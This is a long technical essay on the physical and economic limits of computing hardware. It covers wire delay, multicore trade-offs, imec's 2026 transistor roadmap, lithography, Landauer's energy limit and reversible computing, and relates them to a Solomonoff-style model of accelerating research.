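Signals also take time to travel along wires, so better cooling would not have removed every obstacle to higher clock frequencies. A wire's delay is roughly proportional to its resistance R times its capacitance C. If a wire shrinks by a factor of k in every dimension, its resistance rises by k, because its length falls by k but its cross-section falls by k². Its capacitance falls by k, so RC stays the same. The transistors at either end become k times faster, so the wire's delay takes up a growing share of each clock cycle.

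Wires that cross the whole chip are worse, because designers fill the freed space with more circuits, so these wires don't get shorter. Thinning a wire of fixed length by a factor of k raises its resistance by a factor of k² and leaves its capacitance about the same, so the delay also rises by a factor of k². AnandTech pointed out that the fastest laboratory transistors could already switch at well over 100 GHz in 2005, so the wires were much closer to their limit than the transistors.

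Manufacturers switched from aluminium to copper, which has less resistance, and added more layers of wiring so that connections could be shorter. They also broke long wires into segments joined by repeaters, small circuits that regenerate the signal. With repeaters, the delay grows in proportion to the wire's length rather than to the square of its length, but the repeaters use power. Prescott needed many of them, plus extra pipeline stages just to get signals across the chip. Dennard and colleagues noted, however, that copper's resistivity rises in very narrow wires because electrons scatter off the surfaces.

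The speed of light is a separate limit, and no choice of material can change it. Light travels about 16 cm in one tick at 1.83 GHz, 8 cm at 3.8 GHz and 3 cm at 10 GHz. The first Pentium 4 was less than 1.5 cm across, so light could have crossed it within a tick even at 10 GHz. RC delay matters much more on a chip, but the speed of light matters more between chips, and most in a large machine. A signal takes at least 100 nanoseconds to cross a 30-metre hall, which is 155 ticks of LineShine's 1.55 GHz clock. A higher frequency would only increase the number of ticks spent waiting.

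### More cores

The power equation also shows why chipmakers turned to multiple cores. Suppose a core runs at 80% of its original frequency and, because it can now switch more slowly, at 80% of its original voltage. Its power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and have 1.6 times the throughput.

In a similar comparison quoted by AnandTech, Shekhar Borkar, Intel's director of circuit research, said that two smaller processors could give 70 to 80% more performance, against 40% from one large processor. AnandTech objected that nearly all software would benefit from the 40%, whereas only a small range of programs could easily use the second core. An early Sun Microsystems chip that could run 32 instruction streams at once was more than four times slower than a conventional processor on a single stream.

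Intel's first dual-core desktop chips, the Pentium D line, came out in May 2005, and none ran faster than 3.73 GHz. Dennard and colleagues calculated in 2006 that, with a modest cut in voltage, two more generations could put four times as many processors on a chip for the same total power. Each processor would be about 32% faster, whereas the original scaling rules would have doubled the frequency.

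Server processors have continued in this direction. AMD's Venice, launched in July 2026, has up to 256 cores and 203 billion transistors (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). It has about 1,600 times as many transistors as Prescott, but its peak frequency of just over 5 GHz is only about a third higher.

Specialised chips can also save energy by avoiding much of the overhead of general-purpose processors, which spend much of their energy fetching and scheduling instructions. Graphics processors and AI chips, for instance, apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Horowitz and colleagues saw specialisation as one of the few ways to improve speed and energy use together, but each design helps only with the work it suits.

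### Single-thread performance since 2005

The speed of a single stream of instructions, or thread, kept rising, but more slowly. AnandTech cited a Swedish study that put the growth in processor performance at 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 and 41% from 1996 to 2004. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in a later edition of their standard textbook on computer architecture, gave 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, at most 12% from then until 2015, and 3.5% after that. At these rates, performance improved about eightfold between 2003 and 2015. It would have improved about 60-fold if growth had continued at 41% a year.

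Most of the improvement came from doing more per clock tick. Processors got larger caches, the fast memory close to the core, and became better at guessing which instructions would come next. They also got better at finding independent instructions within a single thread and running them at the same time. That last method does little for a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, so the speed of strictly serial work has risen less than these figures suggest.

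The highest clock frequency of PC processors on sale has barely risen in recent years. Intel (2024) announced a desktop chip, the Core i9-14900KS, that reaches a peak of 6.2 GHz without adjustment by the user, but holds it only when power and temperature allow. It still had the highest frequency of any PC processor in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *New rumour claims with '100%' confidence that AMD's next-gen Zen 6 desktop*. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported in December 2026 that AMD's desktop chips had reached at most 5.7 GHz since 2022. Rumours put AMD's next generation above 6 or even 6.5 GHz, though leakers disagree. Reaching 6.5 GHz would be an increase of only 5% over Intel's 2024 chip.

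### Why faster switches haven't replaced silicon

Transistors that switch at hundreds of gigahertz already exist, but they don't solve the power problem by themselves, because a faster switch doesn't reduce capacitance or voltage. If Prescott had run at 100 GHz with the same capacitance and voltage, its switching power alone would have been 1,500 to 2,000 watts. A replacement for silicon has to use far less energy per switch and work in circuits with billions of parts.

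Cooling ordinary transistors would reduce leakage, because S is proportional to absolute temperature. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, S falls from 60 millivolts to about 15, which would allow much lower threshold and supply voltages. Dennard and colleagues considered low-temperature operation a possible future direction, but refrigeration also uses energy.

A more radical option is to build logic from superconductors, which carry current without resistance. The switch is a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier, which can emit a voltage pulse lasting a few trillionths of a second. A pulse represents a 1, and no pulse represents a 0. Each switching event takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, thousands of times less than in a typical silicon circuit in Prescott's day. In 1999, researchers at Stony Brook University ran a very simple circuit of this kind at 770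 GHz.

These circuits usually operate at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least 70 watts of refrigeration power in theory, and several hundred or more in real refrigerators. Refrigeration therefore offsets much of the energy advantage, though perhaps not all of it in a large machine.

Low density is probably the bigger obstacle. The circuits store a bit as a fixed amount of magnetic flux in a loop of wire. Because their currents are small, the loop has to be tens of micrometres long to hold that flux, whereas a silicon transistor is far less than a micrometre across. A record test circuit in the 2010s had around 800,000 junctions, about as many as a silicon chip had transistors in the late 1980s. Low density is most limiting for memory, and a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data from a slow or distant memory.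 IBM worked on a superconducting computer for more than a decade and stopped in 1983, partly because of trouble with fast memory and partly because silicon was still improving quickly.

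## How much further transistors can shrink: the roadmap to 2041

Transistors kept shrinking after clock frequency stopped rising, and chipmakers expect to shrink them further. The longest public forecast comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with TSMC of Taiwan (the largest contract chipmaker), Intel, Samsung and others. In May 2026, imec updated its roadmap, which now runs from today's N2 generation to A2 in 2041.

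The names show the order of the generations and little else, though they suggest sizes of 2 nanometres and 2 angstroms (0.2 nanometres). Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that they are marketing labels and that nothing on an N2 chip measures 2 nanometres.

### Gate pitch and cell height

The contacted poly pitch (CPP) is the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next. Designers build a chip from rows of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks of logic such as an inverter or a NAND circuit. All the cells in a row have the same height, and each is a whole number of CPPs wide, so the CPP times the cell height gives a basic unit of area. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the distances below, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

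| Node | Year | CPP (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Footprint (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.2 |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.9 |
| A5 | about 2035 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.2 |

The footprint falls 3.2-fold in 12 years, so density doubles about every seven years. If density doubled every two years, it would rise 64-fold over the same period. If the node names were real lengths, going from 2 to 0.3 nanometres would raise density 44-fold.

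These are typical values for each generation and don't match any one company's chips. Intel's 18A process, which competes with N2, has a CPP of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160, so its footprint is about a quarter larger than imec's figure. TSMC's earlier N3 process already had a CPP of 45.

The gate pitch contributes little to the gain, shrinking by only 19% between N2 and A3 and staying the same from A10 to A5. Most of the improvement comes from reducing cell height, which is the spacing of the metal wires multiplied by the number of wire tracks across a cell. At N2, the cell height is 22 nanometres times 6 tracks. By A3, imec plans to use only 3 tracks, mainly by stacking the two transistors of each complementary pair instead of placing them side by side. Much of the later progress would therefore come from rearranging transistors rather than shrinking them.

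The slower pace could also weaken the feedback between computers and research. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate of β = 0.2 for Moore's law came from a period when transistor counts grew 35% a year, but the roadmap projects density growth of about 10% a year. If research effort has to keep rising by 7% a year to sustain that, β is closer to 0.7. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the infinity would then arrive after about 45 years instead of 15. This estimate is rough because there are other ways to get more computing per dollar than increasing density on one layer of silicon, but it suggests that β = 0.2 is optimistic.

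### Why gates can't get much shorter

Each gate pitch has to hold the gate (now roughly 15 nanometres long), a strip of insulation on either side, and a metal contact. Thinner insulation raises the capacitance, and a narrower contact raises the resistance. The more fundamental problem is that a shorter gate loses control of the channel.

In a long channel, the gate alone sets the height of the energy barrier that keeps the transistor off. In a short one, the drain's electric field reaches far enough into the channel to lower the barrier, so more electrons get over it. Because of this short-channel effect, cutting leakage tenfold takes more than the ideal 60 millivolts of gate voltage.

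A common approximation for how far the drain's influence reaches is

λ = √(3 × t_s × t_i / n)

Here t_s is the thickness of the silicon channel, t_i is the thickness of the gate insulation, n is the number of channel sides the gate covers, and 3 is the ratio of the permittivity of silicon to that of silicon dioxide. As a rule of thumb, the channel has to be at least five or six times as long as λ. Suppose the silicon is 5 nanometres thick and the insulation 1 nanometre. A gate on one side gives λ = 3.9 nanometres and a minimum channel length of about 20 nanometres. A gate on three sides lowers the minimum to 11 to 13 nanometres, and a gate on all four sides lowers it to 10 to 12.

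This is why the transistor has changed shape. In the 2010s, manufacturers moved from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of an upright silicon fin. The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of a few thin horizontal silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet. Samsung began producing them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. The stacked sheets improve the gate's control and carry more current for a given area. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, this design can be used until the A10 node.

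Once the gate covers all four sides, the main way left to reduce λ is to make the silicon thinner. Gates shorter than 10 nanometres need channels well under 5 nanometres thick (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*). But electrons move much less easily through very thin silicon, so the transistor carries less current when it is on. Transistors also vary more, and a chip with billions of them has to tolerate the worst as well as the average. A 5-nanometre sheet is only about nine repeats of the silicon crystal thick, so an error of one repeat changes the thickness by 11%, which shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches.

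Very short channels also leak by tunnelling, in which electrons pass through the barrier without having enough energy to get over it. For a barrier of length L and height φ, the probability is roughly proportional to

exp(−2L√(2mφ) / ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the electron's effective mass, which describes how it responds to forces inside the crystal. With a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass a fifth of a free electron's, each nanometre taken off the barrier raises tunnelling about twelvefold. Cooling barely reduces it, because the formula doesn't contain temperature. Real barriers are not rectangular, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem, but they show why it appears quite suddenly below 10 nanometres.

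### Channels a few atoms thick

For A2, imec plans to replace the silicon channel with a two-dimensional material, such as molybdenum disulfide. A single layer is about 0.7 nanometres thick and needs no thinning, so it avoids the loss of mobility that imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* describes for thin silicon. Electrons in these materials also have a higher effective mass than in silicon. If that mass is half a free electron's, the formula above gives about 1,500 times less tunnelling through a 5-nanometre barrier than in the silicon example.

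*Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reported in June that imec, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, had built both n-type and p-type transistors from two-dimensional materials on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer. The gates were 28 nanometres long, the pitch was 50 nanometres, and 94% of the devices worked. Making them with standard production tools is progress in manufacturing. But the gates were about twice as long as those in current silicon chips, so the result doesn't yet demonstrate the advantage the materials are supposed to have. A 6% failure rate would also leave a chip of 100 billion transistors with 6 billion that don't work.

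Wong and colleagues think the contacts are particularly difficult. A useful transistor needs a contact resistance below 100 ohm-micrometres (the resistance multiplied by the transistor's width) at low voltages, but many of the best published results used much higher voltages than a product could. P-type devices still perform worse than n-type ones. Growing a good film can require temperatures above 800 °C, so researchers often grow it elsewhere and transfer it to the wafer, which can damage the film. Nobody has shown that fifteen years is enough to solve these problems, though it may be.

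### Wires, power and memory

The resistance of ordinary contacts and wires rises as they shrink, even with silicon channels. A copper wire needs a lining to stop the metal from spreading into the surrounding insulation. The lining barely conducts and can't get much thinner, so it takes up a larger share of the wire as the wire narrows. Imec expects the finest wires to be made of ruthenium from about A10, because ruthenium's resistance rises less at small sizes. Wong and colleagues report that Samsung cut the resistance of very thin ruthenium wires by 46% by aligning the metal's crystals, and that imec made two layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16-nanometre pitch with a yield above 80%.

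Better wires and transistors may only prevent a loss of speed. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* (2025) simulated a simple test circuit and found that A10 would need an improved transistor design, called a forksheet, just to match the frequency of A14 and N2. A forksheet puts an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors so that they can sit closer together. Its speed also depends on straining the silicon crystal, which helps charge move through it. The paper estimated that transistors without this strain lose a third of their current.

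Another remedy is to supply power from the back of the chip. In most chips, current enters at the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches a transistor. Moving the supply lines to the back wastes less power and leaves more room for signal wires. Intel's 18A chips, on sale since early 2026, combine backside power with gate-all-around transistors, according to Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. TSMC's version, A16, should enter mass production around the end of 2026, with the first products about a year later. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) describes A16 as essentially an N2-generation process with backside power, offering up to 10% more speed or 20% less power. Backside power takes extra design work and mainly suits large, power-hungry chips, so TSMC will continue to offer processes without it.

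On-chip memory has been especially hard to shrink. The usual cell stores one bit in six transistors, four of which form two inverters that maintain each other's state. If the inverters don't match well, the cell can lose its bit, so designers can't shrink it as aggressively as they shrink logic. TSMC's memory cell was the same size in its N3E process of 2023 as in N5 three years earlier. It has since begun shrinking again. TSMC says A14 will fit 48 megabits into a square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as N2P, the improved version of N2. In imec's layouts, the forksheet makes the cell another 22% smaller at A10.

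### Printing finer patterns

Manufacturers print a chip's patterns by projecting light through a mask, and the smallest feature they can print is roughly

R = k × (wavelength) / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. Today's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. They reach a resolution of 13 nanometres, which corresponds to k = 0.32. ASML's newer High-NA machines have an NA of 0.55, which brings the resolution down to 8 nanometres.

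Each wire needs a gap beside it, so the tightest pitch is twice the resolution, or 26 nanometres for the older machines and 16 for High-NA. N2's wire pitch of 22 nanometres is already too fine for one exposure on an older machine. Manufacturers get round this by making the pattern in several steps, which takes time and adds chances for error. By A3, the wire pitch is due to reach 12 to 16 nanometres, which is at or beyond the limit of High-NA. ASML has proposed raising the NA to 0.75, which would allow a pitch of about 12 nanometres by the same formula.

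High-NA has arrived a little late. ASML (2022) planned it for manufacturing in 2025. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using it for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. The older machines can make those layers with the same yield, so High-NA hasn't made these chips denser. By September, Intel had put more than a million wafers through its High-NA machines, although ASML (2026) includes testing and research in that number.

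TSMC has been slower to adopt High-NA, largely because of cost. One machine costs about $380 million (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). The optics also shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction rather than fourfold, so a standard mask covers only half the usual area, and the largest chips need two exposures stitched together. As of April 2026, TSMC had no plans to use High-NA before 2030 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*). In September, TSMC (2026) said it would start using High-NA in volume production in 2030 and aim for larger masks, which avoid the stitching, by 2033. Samsung has announced plans to use High-NA for future memory chips.

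### Cost and development time

Moore's original concern was the cost of a transistor, which is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. With density growing 10% a year, the cost of a wafer can also grow 10% a year before transistors get more expensive. When density doubled every two years, the cost of a wafer could grow 41% a year.

That leaves little room for more expensive machines and extra processing steps. IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by as much as 20% in 2027, which would cancel the savings from almost two years of the roadmap's density gains. Part of the increase may be temporary, because chipmakers currently can't meet the demand for AI chips, and that can raise prices even if production costs stay the same. But a manufacturer could follow the roadmap exactly and still not sell cheaper transistors. A buyer would then benefit only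 from lower power use or from fitting more into the same space.

A new generation also takes five to seven years to go from development to large-scale production, according to TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, quoted in TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). Companies work on several generations at once, so a new one still appears about every three years, with smaller improvements in between. But an idea that isn't in development by late 2026 will probably not reach large-scale production before 2031, and this kind of delay would slow a speed explosion.

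### What manufacturers have announced

TSMC's plans agree well with the first part of the roadmap. Its A14 process should enter production in 2028. TSMC promises more than 20% higher logic density than N2, close to the 22% calculated from imec's figures, and either up to 15% more speed at the same power or up to 30% less power at the same speed. A13, due in 2029, is a direct shrink of A14 that saves another 6% of area, according to TSMC (2026). At these rates, density would double roughly every ten years, slower than the seven-year average in imec's forecast.

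The faster progress in imec's forecast comes later and depends on stacked transistors, which nobody yet manufactures in volume. By September 2026, imec had raised the share of lower transistors that worked in its test devices from 45% to 85%. Samsung has also presented research on stacked transistors (Chen, 2026, *Samsung showcases 3D stacked transistor breakthrough for next-gen chips*). In June, IBM, which no longer manufactures chips in volume, announced a stacked design called "0.7 nm", which is again only a label. IBM said the design would allow at least another decade of scaling (Chen, 2026, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*).

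### How earlier forecasts fared

Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) summarised an industry roadmap that expected further shrinking to become uneconomical by 2021, after which manufacturers would increase density by adding layers. The date was wrong, since TSMC brought out its N3 process in 2023 and N2 in 2025, but the general idea has held up better. The gate pitch is now due to stall around 2030, and imec expects stacking to provide much of the later gain, so the forecast may prove to be about a decade early.

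Optimists have usually been right that transistors would keep shrinking, but they have overestimated the pace. In 2016, Intel's head of manufacturing made the company's case for continued progress (Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*), but Intel's next process reached volume production only in 2019, about three years later than first planned. Around 2020, imec forecast that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. Its figures now show density rising by only about 50% between 2026 and 2030.

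The institute's dates have also slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* described an earlier roadmap in which stacked transistors would arrive with A10 in 2028. They are now due with A7 in 2033. A2 was due in 2036 on the 2022 roadmap, according to Bits&Chips, and in 2039 by 2025, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*. It is now due in 2041, which is 15 years away in 2026, a year further off than it was in 2022. Another version of the roadmap, which Wccftech published, puts A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043, which would stretch the doubling time from seven years to about eight.

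## The least energy a computation can use

Extra transistors are useful only if the chip can get rid of the heat they produce. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, produces up to 700 watts of heat on about 8 square centimetres of silicon. If designers doubled the number of transistors without reducing the energy each one uses to switch, they would have to remove twice as much heat, halve the clock frequency or leave half the chip idle. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) assumes for illustration that only half of a chip's area is active.

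A computer's throughput is the number of operations it performs per joule multiplied by the power it draws in watts. The leading AI supercomputers have grown mostly by drawing more power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), each year their power needs doubled while their performance per watt rose only 1.34-fold. The largest, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Ten more doublings would bring a single machine to about 300 gigawatts, ten times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power can't keep doubling for long, so further growth will increasingly depend on efficiency.

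### Landauer's principle

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at absolute temperature T releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B T ln 2

Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen by k_B ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings, at temperature T, must gain at least that much entropy by absorbing at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

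Ordinary logic constantly erases information. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output, and three different input pairs produce an output of 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output.

A circuit that held each bit with only Landauer's minimum energy, k_B T ln 2, would be useless, because heat would keep flipping the bits. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E / k_B T), which is one half when E is k_B T ln 2. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors faces this chance once per tick of its 1.83 GHz clock, limiting errors to about one a year requires a barrier of 64 k_B T, or 92 times Landauer's minimum. Accepting an error every second would lower the barrier only to 46 k_B T. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, similarly allow ten to a hundred times the minimum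 for reliability.

Today's chips use far more than Landauer's minimum. Sandia News puts the smallest gate energy in a "3 nm" chip at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, down from 10⁻¹⁵ in 1997. That is still about 1,700 times the minimum. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts CMOS switching energy at about a million times the minimum. The two figures probably differ because a working circuit also has to charge its wires and often uses larger transistors.

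Physicists have come much closer to the limit with a single bit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used a vortex, a tiny whirl of current around a thread of magnetic flux, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The vortex could rest in either of two neighbouring positions, which could represent 0 and 1, and an alternating current pushed it between them. The heat was too small to measure directly, so they calculated the work from how far the vortex's motion lagged behind the force. At one location, a cycle used as little as four times Landauer's minimum energy for that temperature.

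The experiment moved a single bit without erasing it. Erasure was tested only in a simulation, where it took at most ten times the minimum energy. At the same location, driving the vortex at 100 kilohertz took about ten times as much work as driving it at 0.3 kilohertz, and even 100 kilohertz is about 18,000 times slower than the H100's clock.

### An estimate for CMOS chips

Landauer's principle gives a minimum for each erased bit, but a chip designer needs to know the minimum for a useful operation. Ho and colleagues estimated it for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. They chose such low precision because some AI calculations tolerate it and because it gives an optimistic limit. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

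E = Q N_t + C L N_w V²

| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Transistors switched per operation, N_t | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged per operation, N_w | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

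The middle values are geometric means of the ranges.

The count of switches is based on a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues rounded this down to 300 because engineers can usually use slightly fewer transistors when they design the circuit as a whole. The lower figure of 30 assumes that about a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, as in a typical circuit. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the count by ten.

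The H100 suggests that this overhead is realistic. It has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per tick. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

The lower figures for the wires are harder to believe. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and better insulation could cut it by a factor of about four at most, but the range includes a tenfold cut. Ho and colleagues took the average wire to be five times as long as the gate pitch, which is roughly the ratio in the H100. At that ratio, the upper figure for wire length, 190 nanometres, corresponds to a gate pitch of 38 nanometres, close to the 39 that imec expects in 2038. The lower figure would require a pitch of 2.5 nanometres, about a sixteenth of what imec expects.

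In theory, a circuit can run on as little as 0.036 volts, but its transistors would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Other studies found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and have more time to leak current.

With the middle values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. If the wires stay 190 nanometres long, the result drops to 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

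Ho and colleagues sampled at random from each full range and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. This is about half the figure from the middle values, because in each sample the larger of the two energies makes up most of the sum. At this efficiency, each operation takes about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), or 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

The paper also contains two small errors. It gives k_B T ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is k_B T without the ln 2. Its best case for the wires is 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but its own ranges give 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Neither should much affect the central estimate, which comes from sampling the ranges directly.

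The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To compare this with the limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of digits, as the work does in long multiplication. On that assumption, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

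The estimate of a 207-fold remaining improvement has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be as low as 40-fold or as high as 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for energy efficiency. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, a 40-fold improvement about 14, and a 1,000-fold improvement about 27. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a shorter doubling time of two years, which would reduce the 21 years to about 15.

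### Where the chips of 2026 stand

NVIDIA's Rubin chip went into full production in 2026. NVIDIA lists it at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. (It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits, but only for sparse calculations, in which the chip can skip some of the numbers.) According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, the chip's power rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The table uses the higher rating.

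| Chip | Precision | Operations per joule | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207-fold |
| Meta's MTIA | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10¹² | 140-fold |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310-fold |

At 16 bits, Rubin is a little over 20% more efficient than the H100. Four years of progress at 40% a year would have made it 3.8 times as efficient. Rubin is also less efficient than MTIA, which Epoch AI listed in 2024 as the most efficient chip at this precision. NVIDIA has concentrated on low-precision arithmetic, which AI systems increasingly use. Gains from lowering precision will run out, since a number can't have fewer than one bit.

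Rubin is also evidence that the square rule overestimates the speedup from using fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin about 9 times as fast, while the rule predicts 16 times, so Rubin looks further from the limit at 4 bits than at 16. On either measure, there is still room for a more than hundredfold improvement.

Rubin uses only about 66 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, which is already below the CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation given in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). That paper cites Ho and colleagues as one of its sources, but their central estimate is much lower, at 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and about 3.4 at 16 bits.

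### The energy of moving data

Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, although moving data over longer distances often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Their paper gives these typical costs for current chips:

| Action | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
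| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes about as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations, so a chip gets close to its advertised efficiency only if it uses each number it fetches hundreds of times. Multiplying two large matrices allows this, because each number in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is used in 1,000 multiplications. AI systems rely heavily on matrix multiplication. Many scientific simulations reuse their data much less, so a more efficient arithmetic unit would reduce their energy use only slightly.

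Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain's grey matter also uses far more power for communication (about 1.7 watts) than for computation (0.05 watts). They propose chips that store data next to the arithmetic circuits or do the arithmetic inside the memory. The existing chips of this kind that they list have at best a modest advantage. Intel's Loihi 2 reaches about 15 trillion operations per joule, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100 in the same list, but the two chips' operations are not really equivalent.

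Epoch AI estimates that graphics processors use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. NVIDIA's specification for Rubin is much more favourable, at 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt site. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment, so the chips presumably run below their reported 2.3-kilowatt rating much of the time.

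### Energy and the price of computing

For now, energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues noted that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free, the total cost would fall 11-fold. A 207-fold improvement in efficiency would then cut the electricity bill to about $15. Together, the two changes would let a dollar buy about 2,300 times as much computing, which is the maximum if electricity prices stay constant.

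This limit puts a ceiling on x in Solomonoff's equations, the computing power that a dollar buys. With R = 0.1 and the H100 as the starting point, x reaches 2,300 when the community of researchers is about 50 times its original size, roughly twelve weeks before the predicted infinity. The ceiling prevents the infinity but doesn't change the growth predicted before those last twelve weeks.

### Reversible computing

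All these figures are for a circuit that throws away its energy every time it switches. Landauer's principle doesn't require this. It sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a computation that erases nothing has no known minimum.

Even an AND can be computed without erasing information. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original values.

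The drawback is that intermediate results pile up. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Landauer concluded that these results would soon fill a computer's memory, and he gave up on the idea. In 1973, his colleague Charles Bennett solved the problem. The computer runs the calculation forward, stores the answer and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the intermediate results without erasing them. This takes extra steps, since the machine does the work once in each direction.

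The circuit also has to recover its electrical energy. In a normal chip, a supply at fixed voltage V delivers CV² to charge a capacitance C. Half of this turns into heat on the way, however low the resistance, and the other half turns into heat when the capacitance discharges. An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually over a time T. The current is then CV/T, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

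(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

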